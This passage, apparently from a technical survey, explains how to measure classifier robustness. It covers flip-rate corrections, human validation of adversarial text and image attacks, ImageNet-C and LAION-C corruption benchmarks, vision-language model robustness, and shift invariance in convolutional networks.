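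| Sentiment changed | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Only the 880 reviews in the first row are valid tests of invariance, and the classifier failed on 50 of them. The true failure rate is

(150 − 100) / (1,000 − 120) = 50/880 ≈ 5.7%

The uncorrected figure is more than twice as high. If the classifier labeled all the original reviews correctly, it was right to change its answer on the 100 reviews. Its unchanged answers on the 20 reviews in the bottom row are errors, though they count as passes in the flip rate. These errors are cases of excessive invariance, which needs separate tests. A perfect classifier would have flipped on exactly 120 reviews, for a flip rate of 12%.

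Instead of collecting 1,000 labels, the tester can label all 150 flipped reviews and a random 50 of the others. This counts the real failures exactly and leaves only the number of valid passes to estimate. The 5.7% estimate then has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 for a random sample of 200 reviews.

Both calculations assume that the people labeling the reviews make no mistakes. In practice, they disagree with the official labels even on unmodified reviews, so the sample should include some unmodified reviews too.

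### How people read attacked texts

Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs that a program has altered step by step until the classifier makes a mistake. Morris and colleagues studied two such programs for text, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words with supposed synonyms, and their developers intended them to preserve the meaning.

For each combination of program and dataset, Morris and colleagues picked 100 successful attacks at random. Ten crowd workers saw each original text beside its altered version and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4, which stood for "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

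Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. Like many such programs, it represents words and sentences as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar two embeddings are on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Based on further ratings, the researchers set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. On three sets of reviews, the average rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The share of successful attacks on BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

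Strict thresholds also block many harmless replacements, so we can't conclude that all the lost attacks were invalid. Some of the remaining attacks clearly exposed real failures in the model. For example, changing "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films…" changed BERT's prediction.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 participants judge more than 3,000 short reviews between them, some original and some altered by one of nine attack programs. Each participant labeled five original and five altered reviews as positive or negative, in mixed order, and never saw two versions of the same review in this part of the study. Participants gave the official label to 88.78% of the original reviews but only 71.86% of the altered ones.

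| Attack | Texts given the original label |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |

Guessing between two possible answers would give 50%, so BAE and CLARE preserved little of the original sentiment. BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack all use a language model to propose words that fit the sentence. This may explain the low figures, since "terrible" fits almost anywhere that "wonderful" does.

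TextFooler's altered texts did nearly as well as the unmodified texts, although their average rating for meaning had been well below 4. The samples were different, but the results are compatible because replacing "ride" with "motorbike" spoils the meaning of a sentence without making the review more or less favorable. Ratings of meaning can therefore understate an attack's validity as a test of sentiment classifiers.

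Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the remaining 28.14% of attacked texts as ones that people would put in a different class. That overstates the effect of the attacks, because people also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the original texts. If m is the share of attacked texts whose sentiment really changed, and readers go wrong on a share e of all texts, the expected disagreement is

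m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e

Setting this equal to 28.14%, with e at 11.22%, gives an m of about 22%. The estimate is rough because people may find attacked texts harder to read than ordinary ones.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of altered words and the chance that people would give the original label. Changing one word can reverse a review's sentiment, so limiting the number of changed words can't replace checking that the original label still applies.

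Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did the most thorough filtering for *Adversarial GLUE*, a set of attacked texts for several language tasks. Crowd workers qualified by labeling at least 85% of 20 practice texts correctly. Five of them then labeled each attacked text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label. Wang, Xu and colleagues write that around 90% of the attacked texts were invalid or ambiguous, but this figure includes the 60–80% that automatic filters removed before anyone saw them. Those texts fooled only some of the models or had too many altered words. Of the texts that people did see, 30–40% were rejected because too few workers agreed and another 20–30% because the majority chose a new label.

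### Attacked images that people also misread

Researchers often assume that an attack on an image is valid if it changes no pixel by more than a small amount. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "ship". The attack could change each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The paper's best network, trained to resist such attacks, classified 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly.

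Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, then labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had given the picture features of the wrong class. The other invalid images no longer showed any object clearly.

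Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would classify only about 90% of all 10,000 attacked images correctly, assuming people would recognize every image that the network did. Therefore, 100% is not a sensible target on this benchmark.

The correction is less certain here than in the film review example, because robust accuracy depends on every allowed version of an image and the attack produced only one. When that version was invalid, the network might also have failed on a valid version that the attack did not produce. Robust accuracy over valid changes is therefore between 73.7%, if this were true of all 727 images, and 81.0%, if it were true of none.

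The panel was also small, and its members knew the dataset well. The share of invalid images may be lower for ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks misled people more easily when the target network had been trained to resist attacks.

Programs that generate new test images can change the label far more often. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), Riccio and Tonella ran five of these programs on images of the digit 5 from two collections. Two people classified each result, and the researchers excluded any image that only one of them recognized as a digit. When the programs started from photographs of house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid-looking images still showed a 5. People accepted 90% of the images from one program, Sinvad, as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. A classifier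 that gave a new answer for the rest may well have been right.

### Letting a program do the checking

Because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, many testers use an automatic check instead. Riccio and Tonella compared two such checks with their human labels. Both checks use a network trained to reproduce the training images, and reject any image that the network reproduces poorly. The checks agreed with people 78% of the time on whether an image belonged to the collection. But they accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, since a clear picture of a 1 looks like the training data even if it was originally a 5. They also rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers from another program, DeepJanus, although people could read 61% of them.

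Similarity thresholds for text have a related weakness, because they measure how close two texts are in general and not whether the label is the same. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used a more demanding check. A language model estimates the probability that the original text implies the changed one, and the probability of the reverse. The score is the lower of the two:

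score = min(P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x))

Checking that the original and changed texts imply each other catches missing information. "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" implies "the plot was weak", but not the other way round. A separate check rejects texts that have become much less fluent. Chen and Besenk report that human annotators found the label unchanged in a high share of the texts that passed.

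Their examples show that choosing a threshold is hard. Weakening "superb" to "good" in the sentence about the acting scores 0.74. Changing "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" scores 0.65, though it turns praise into criticism. A threshold of 0.6 would accept both changes, and one of 0.8 would reject both.

A large language model can judge whether the original and perturbed texts have the same meaning. In *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a collection of text perturbations, Llama-3.3-70B did this for 313 pairs of texts. On average, it answered "same" for 67% of the pairs with edits meant to preserve the meaning, and for 15% of those with edits meant to change the content. The model can tell the two groups apart, but it makes mistakes on individual pairs. For example, it judged that a question beginning "What is the capital of France" had the same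 meaning as one beginning "Why did the capital of France". It also tended to reject different ways of writing the same data structure, though Tran had very few examples of these.

Language models can also be worse than people at recognizing damaged inputs. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, GPT-4 correctly labeled 44% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, while the three people averaged about 64%. Using GPT-4 as the only judge would have excluded many images that people could still recognize.

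An automatic check that wrongly accepts perturbed inputs makes the classifier look worse than it is, by counting correct changes of answer as failures. A check that wrongly rejects inputs can make the classifier look better than it is, if the rejected inputs are the ones the classifier often gets wrong. Testers should therefore have people label samples of both the accepted and the rejected inputs.

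## Testing with noise, blur, weather and compression

Poor light, rain, camera movement and file compression damage photographs, usually without changing what they show. A program can imitate this damage at a chosen strength on thousands of labeled images. Researchers call such a perturbation a corruption if nobody chose it to fool the classifier.

### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruptions to the images that ImageNet reserves for validation:

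| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, and impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as bit errors do. Elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small regions. Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption between images, for example by generating new fog for each one.

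Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because a network trained on them would seem more robust than it is. They supply four others, such as speckle noise and spatter, for use during development. Testing on many kinds of corruption also shows when a fix works on only one of them. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran the images through a noise-removal program first, ResNet-50 did worse overall, probably because the program also removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

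The ImageNet-C paper describes damage ranging from negligible to "pulverizing" but reports no human accuracy on the corrupted images. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C for a different purpose, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. Some classifier errors at that severity may therefore be on images that people couldn't classify either.

### Mean corruption error

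Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize the 75 error rates in one number. For each corruption c, they add up the network's error rates E(s, c) over the severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so that it measures only the accuracy lost to the corruption:

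Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Suppose a small benchmark has two corruptions with two severities each, and these are the error rates:

| | Clean | Mild fog | Thick fog | Mild noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 40% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| New network | 20% | 42% | 70% | 60% | 84% |

The corruption error is (42 + 70)/(60 + 80) = 80% for fog and (60 + 84)/(70 + 90) = 90% for noise, so the mCE is 85%. The relative corruption error is (22 + 50)/(20 + 40) = 120% for fog and (40 + 64)/(30 + 50) = 130% for noise, an average of 125%. The new network makes fewer errors than the baseline in every column, but it loses a quarter more accuracy than the baseline does when the images are damaged.

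Hendrycks and Dietterich found a milder form of this pattern in real networks:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

They concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 on corrupted images came mostly from better overall accuracy. However, the last two rows show that DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a model handles corruption.

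Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes the corruptions comparable, but the resulting scores don't show how often a network fails. Multiplying the ratios by AlexNet's published error rates shows that ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images, compared with 24% of the clean ones. The division also gives more weight to corruptions that harmed AlexNet less. AlexNet lost only 17 points of accuracy to JPEG compression but 49 to impulse noise, so an extra point lost to JPEG compression raises relative mCE almost three times as much as one lost to impulse noise. Without JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion, ResNet-50's relative mCE would be about 99% instead of 105%. The figures therefore support the claim that robustness barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50, but they are weak evidence that it declined.

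### ImageNet-P and its image sequences

ImageNet-C measures accuracy. For the stability of predictions, Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P, which turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames. There are ten kinds of sequence, including snow, motion blur, changing brightness and a picture that slides sideways one pixel at a time. In most of them, each frame is a slightly changed copy of the one before. The flip probability is the share of neighboring frames with different predictions:

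FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)}

Here m is the number of sequences, n is the number of frames in each, and j runs from 2 to n. As with the corruption error, they divide the result for each kind of sequence by AlexNet's. The mean flip rate is the average of these ratios over the ten kinds.

Comparing each frame with the one before it can give a different result from comparing it with the original. If a network labels the first of 31 frames "toucan" and the other 30 "pelican", its prediction changes in only one of 30 pairs, or 3.3%, although 30 frames have a different label from the original. A network that alternates between the two labels changes its prediction in 100% of pairs, although it is right about half the time. In the noise sequences, where each frame is a separate noisy copy of the clean image, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every frame with the original instead.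 By that measure, faint Gaussian noise changed ResNet-50's prediction about 14% of the time.

Networks can rank differently on accuracy and stability. VGG-19 is less accurate than the smaller ResNet-18 on corrupted images (mCE of 88.9% against 84.7%), but its predictions are more stable under small perturbations (mean flip rate of 66.9% against 72.8%).

### Why the benchmark aged

The kinds of image damage in ImageNet-C were new to networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many later models were trained on hundreds of millions of web images, where blur, grain and heavy compression are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C may now show only that a model was trained on images with such damage.

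They searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, and found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION-400M on a standard measure of distance between sets of image features, while their own new test images were about 70 units away. This supports the explanation, but they did not train the same model with and without damaged images, so they can't say how much of the improvement comes from familiarity with damaged images.

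### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as "bird" and "boat", producing about 131,000 images. They tested 58 vision models, and also tested the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample.

Nineteen students classified 11,400 images in a darkened laboratory. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, after which the student had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table compares the best person for each distortion with the best of the models that the paper reports individually. The last column gives results for a model that Li and colleagues trained on the distortions.

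| Distortion | Effect on the image | Best person | Best model | Model trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar color | 58.0% | 53.6% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | Displaces regions and color channels | 78.7% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short colored strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
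| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, stars and squares | 40.4% | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with pieces of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% | 67.4% |

The last column shows whether the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified. Li and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so most of the images do contain enough information. The exception is the strongest stickers, which cover about 92% of the object. Even the specially trained model reached only 14.3% on these, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This check also doesn't show that the object itself is still recognizable, because a model can learn to guess "boat" from a strip of water.

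The best models match or beat the best people on most of the distortions. The best single model averaged 67.5% across all six. The human equivalent is 55.2%, which combines the best person's score on each distortion because each student saw only two. All students together averaged 47.0%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. The models' lead over people is largest for geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. Li and colleagues suspect that when shapes or stickers hide the object, the models use what remains of the background. The time limit may also have lowered the students' scores.

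To find out whether models and people fail on the same images, Li and colleagues computed their error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For example, if a model and a person are each right on half the images, p_e is 0.5, and if they agree on 70% of the images, κ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The models' κ values stayed below about 0.45, where 1 would mean that a model and a person got exactly the same images right and wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the models reach high accuracy in a different way from people. But only one person saw each distorted image, so the data don't show how often two people would have agreed.

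### VLM-RobustBench

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. With multiple-choice questions, a tester can corrupt the image, leave the question unchanged and count the correct answers. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) did this in *VLM-RobustBench* with 133 settings, made up of 42 changes at three severities each and seven changes that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down.

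They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters: five versions of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2, and one of Gemma 3. The main results exclude the two Qwen models that reason at length before answering, which leaves nine. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without any image. Including the image raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Corrupting an image can't lower accuracy much if the model hardly uses it, so the MMBench results are more informative about robustness.

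The mildest glass blur lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while the most extreme darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 0.3 points. The largest losses, between 26 and 34 points, came from a setting that enlarges the image sixfold. Enlargement alone doesn't remove information, so losses this large suggest that the setting also changes the image in another way, such as by cropping it or later shrinking it.

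Saxena and colleagues conclude that how damaged an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. This is clearest when comparing different corruptions. Within a single corruption, stronger settings usually did more harm on MMBench, where the average rank correlation between severity and lost accuracy was 0.71, but the correlation was only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. Accuracy failed to fall steadily across the three severity levels in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. A random order would fail 83% of the time, because only one of the six possible orders is the expected one. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, since the tests used 869 and 532 questions and many of the differences were tiny.

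Glass blur is unusual because its mildest level did the most harm. For the Qwen models, the loss shrank from 7.0 points to 5.6 and then 4.1 as severity increased. Glass blur swaps neighboring pixels at random and smooths the result, and the three levels differ only in the amount of smoothing. More smoothing may hide the jagged edges that the swapping creates. If so, the researchers' severity scale was wrong for this corruption. They set all the scales themselves and did not ask people to rate the images.

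Turning the image upside down lowered the MMBench score by 10.3 points, and inverting its colors lowered it by 10.1. Such changes can alter the correct answer to a question about position or color, but Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers, so some responses marked wrong may be correct.

Results for newer models are narrower. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, added Gaussian noise to computer-generated scenes and asked ten commercially hosted models about geometry and physics. At the highest noise level, Claude Opus 5 lost the most accuracy, falling from 62.4% to 56.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 50.8% to 49.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only from 64.1% to 64.0%. Always giving the most common answer would score roughly 37%, so the weaker models had little accuracy above that baseline to lose.

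*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a similar result for GLM-5.3 on MMMU-Pro. Noise with a standard deviation of up to 10% of the brightness range had no measurable effect, while a standard deviation equal to the whole range lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 41.3%. Gaussian noise was not among the most harmful corruptions for the open-weight models either, so these results do not show whether newer models can cope with glass blur or enlarged images.

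### Averages, worst cases and severe failures

With 133 results per model, the choice of summary can change which model looks most robust. Saxena and colleagues report the largest accuracy drop under any single setting and a severe-failure rate, which is the share of settings that cost a model more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The table shows both for four models on MMBench, with the average drop calculated from their other figures:

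| Model | Clean accuracy | Average drop | Largest drop | Severe-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 points | 29.4 points | 3.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 points | 33.9 points | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3% | 2.8 points | 32.1 points | 8.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 points | 30.5 points | 9.8% |

Molmo2-8B has the largest single drop of the nine models, but it fails severely in only six settings, compared with 13 for InternVL3.5-4B. Every model's largest drop comes from the sixfold enlargement, so the column of largest drops compares the models on that setting alone. It is useful only to people whose software enlarges images.

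An average can hide rare but severe drops. If three settings each cause a 30-point drop and the other 130 cause none, the average drop is 0.7 points. The average also depends on which settings the benchmark includes. Ten of the 42 graded changes in VLM-RobustBench alter color or brightness, and adding more of these mostly harmless changes would make every model look better.

The severe-failure rate measures how common large losses are, but it depends on the threshold for a severe loss. Gemma 3 has a rate of 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, where its clean accuracy is 33.0% and a loss of 3.3 points counts as severe. On MMBench, its threshold is 8.5 points.

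Robust accuracy differs from all three summaries because it requires a correct answer to the same input under every change. Suppose fog causes errors on one tenth of the images and noise causes errors on a different tenth, and the model classifies all of these images correctly when they are clean. The average drop and the largest drop are both 10 points, but robust accuracy is 20 points below clean accuracy.

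### Measuring movement inside the network

Many vision models don't produce a class directly. They turn an image into an embedding, which other programs then use to classify the image or to estimate how far away objects are. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far corruptions move this embedding. They tested four versions of OpenAI's CLIP and two of Meta's DINOv2 with nine perturbations, including JPEG compression, fog and glass blur. Their main measure, DivergenceRadius, takes three steps:

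1. Apply the perturbation to the image at several strengths.
2. Compute the embedding of each version and scale it to length one.
3. Find the smallest ball that contains all these embeddings, and report its radius.

The radius is 0 if the embedding never moves and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler measure based on the two embeddings that are furthest apart:

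R = (1 − smallest cosine)/2

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Three embeddings at 120 degrees to one another are spread evenly around a circle. Their DivergenceRadius is 1, but their R is only 0.75 because no two of them are opposite. Real perturbations did not come close to such extremes, and the two measures led to the same conclusions.

CLIP ViT-L/14 had an average radius of 0.084 under JPEG compression. At that radius, the embeddings of any two versions of an image are at most about 10 degrees apart. The comparable DINOv2 model had a radius of 0.038, but its embeddings moved more than CLIP's under defocus blur.

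Measuring movement doesn't require labels or a finished classifier, and it detects changes too small to alter a prediction. Liu and colleagues found that movement also predicts lost accuracy. Across the nine perturbations, the correlation between average movement and average accuracy loss was between 0.89 and 0.94 for two classifiers on two image datasets. Glass blur lowered the CLIP classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 59.0%, while changes in contrast lowered it by only 1.1 points.

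These correlations compare perturbations within one model. Comparing different models is riskier, because a shift of the same size matters more where the embeddings of different classes lie close together. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bao and colleagues in which corruptions made CLIP's embeddings of different classes more alike. DivergenceRadius follows one image at a time, so it can't detect this loss of separation.

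A small radius can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues tried to improve CLIP by training it only to keep the embeddings of original and compressed images together, the radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16%. The model had probably learned to give almost every image the same embedding. When they also trained it to keep the embeddings of original images close to their old values, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%.

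Moving a corrupted image's features back toward those of the clean image doesn't necessarily restore a model's accuracy. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), researchers repaired the features of corrupted images before passing them to an unchanged language model. Accuracy on questions about the images changed by less than one point for every type and strength of corruption they tested.

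## Testing with shifts, rotations and changes of size

Shifting a photograph by one pixel moves its pixels without altering them, unlike adding fog or noise. People cannot see the shift, but it often changes the class that a convolutional network predicts.

### Four one-pixel tests

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made two versions of each photograph that differed by one pixel in position or size, using four methods:

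| Test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | A random square from the photograph, resized to fit the network's input | The same square, moved one pixel diagonally |
| Black border | The photograph, shrunk to 100 pixels on its shorter side and placed at random on a black canvas | The same picture, moved one pixel |
| Filled border | As above, but with the canvas filled by blending nearby pixels | The same picture, moved one pixel |
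| Rescaling | The shrunken photograph on a black canvas | The same picture, enlarged from 100 to 101 pixels |

Flip rates reached about 30% in some of these tests. The table shows two of the tests for networks from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras:

| Network | Crop | Black border |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
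| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

The two copies of ResNet-50 have flip rates that differ by a factor of two on cropped images, so a rate measured on one copy may not hold for another. Near-ties between classes probably don't explain most of the flips, because in the black-border test the probability that the PyTorch ResNet-50 assigned to its original answer changed by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

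Each way of handling the border has a side effect. Moving a crop removes some pixels at the edges and brings in new ones, so the two versions contain slightly different information. The black canvas keeps every pixel of the picture, but the border and the picture's small size are unusual for the network. When Azulay and Weiss made the embedded picture nearly as large as the canvas, the flip rate fell to about 10%. They conclude that the unfamiliar size causes most of the extra flips, although a larger picture also leaves less black border.

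### Why convolution does not guarantee invariance

If an image moves by one pixel, the responses of a convolutional filter also move by one pixel, a property called equivariance. Adding up the responses over all positions gives a total that doesn't depend on where the object is. A network with only these steps would be invariant to shifts, apart from effects at the border.

Most networks also discard responses to save computation. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second position in each direction. Suppose a filter detects the tip of a toucan's beak and responds at just one of eight positions in a row, and the next layer keeps the even positions:

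| | Responses at positions 1 to 8 | Kept responses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Shifted by one | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Original, blurred | 0, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| Shifted by one, blurred | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0, 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/2 |

Without blurring, the beak disappears after a shift of one position and returns after a shift of two. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows the same alternation in a small image example. The blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbor. Half of every spike then ends up at even positions and half at odd ones, so the sum is the same whether the layer keeps the even or the odd positions.

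When a network has several strides, they multiply. Azulay and Weiss give a combined factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested. Exact invariance therefore holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600.

According to the sampling theorem, regular samples determine a signal completely only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A layer that keeps every second position can therefore represent only patterns that repeat every four positions or more slowly. Faster patterns turn into false slow ones. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. For example, the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes either 1, 1 or 0, 0, depending on where the sampling starts. If the pattern is blurred first, the result is 1/2, 1/2 for either starting position.

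Azulay and Weiss used the theorem to derive a condition for invariance. Suppose the kept responses r(xᵢ) are enough to reconstruct the response r(x) at every position, using a fixed interpolation curve B:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is the same for every kept position. A shift doesn't change the sum on the left, so it can't change the sum of the kept responses either.

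### Anti-aliased networks

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added blurring to existing networks. Many of them use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group. Applied to pairs in the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, it gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a one-step shift, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang's version has three steps:

1. Take the maximum of every pair of neighbors, including overlapping pairs.
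2. Blur the result.
3. Keep every second value.

With the 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 blur, the two results are 1/2, 1, 1/2, 1 and 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4. Both add up to 3, whereas ordinary max-pooling gives sums of 2 and 4.

An unmodified ResNet-50 gave the same answer for two random shifts of the same ImageNet photograph 89.2% of the time. Adding a five-value blur raised this to 91.3%. The blur also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information. ResNet-101, which has about twice as many layers, reached only 89.8% consistency without the blur.

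The blur also lowered ResNet-50's flip rate between neighboring frames in Hendrycks and Dietterich's image sequences, from 11.3% to 9.5% for changes of size and from 6.8% to 5.7% for rotations. In a timing test on a smaller network, the widest blur increased running time by 12%.

Blurring doesn't fully solve the problem because networks also contain nonlinear steps. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.3 from each blurred response in the beak example and then applies ReLU. The original responses 0, 1/2, 0, 0 become 0, 0.2, 0, 0, while the shifted responses 0, 1/4, 1/4, 0 all become zero. The two sums were equal before this step, but now they are 0.2 and 0. Azulay and Weiss make the same argument with a wider blur. When they tested Zhang's networks on small pictures with black borders, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of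 the predictions.

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) avoid this problem in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. A layer with a stride of 2 can keep any of four grids, each combining the even or odd rows with the even or odd columns. A one-pixel shift moves the values from one grid to another. Their layer keeps the grid with the largest sum of squared values, so it selects the same values before and after the shift. ReLU then has the same effect in both cases.

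This guarantee requires cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. Because no pixels are lost or added, researchers can study the effect of strides separately from that of the border. On CIFAR-10, the new layer raised ResNet-18's consistency under cyclic shifts from 90.9% to 100%. With ordinary crops and standard padding, consistency rose from 90.8% to only 95.1%. Such crops differ slightly at their borders, and Chaman and Dokmanić explain that each layer amplifies these differences and spreads them across the image.

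### Why training on shifted crops is only a partial cure

Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, but only of the training photographs. A network can learn to classify those crops correctly without becoming invariant to shifts of other images.

Photographers also tend to frame their subjects in similar ways. Azulay and Weiss found that almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the dog's face in the center. They then used ResNet-50 features to measure how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest training images. In the crop test, the flip rate was close to zero for the most typical images and close to 30% for the least typical.

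Chaman and Dokmanić saw a similar effect when they turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. A network trained on shifted images had a consistency of 97.8% on upright images but 84.9% on inverted ones, while their grid-selecting network stayed at 100%. Both networks classified only about 45% of the inverted images correctly, so perfect invariance to shifts did not help much with recognizing upside-down objects.

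### Searching for the worst rotation and shift

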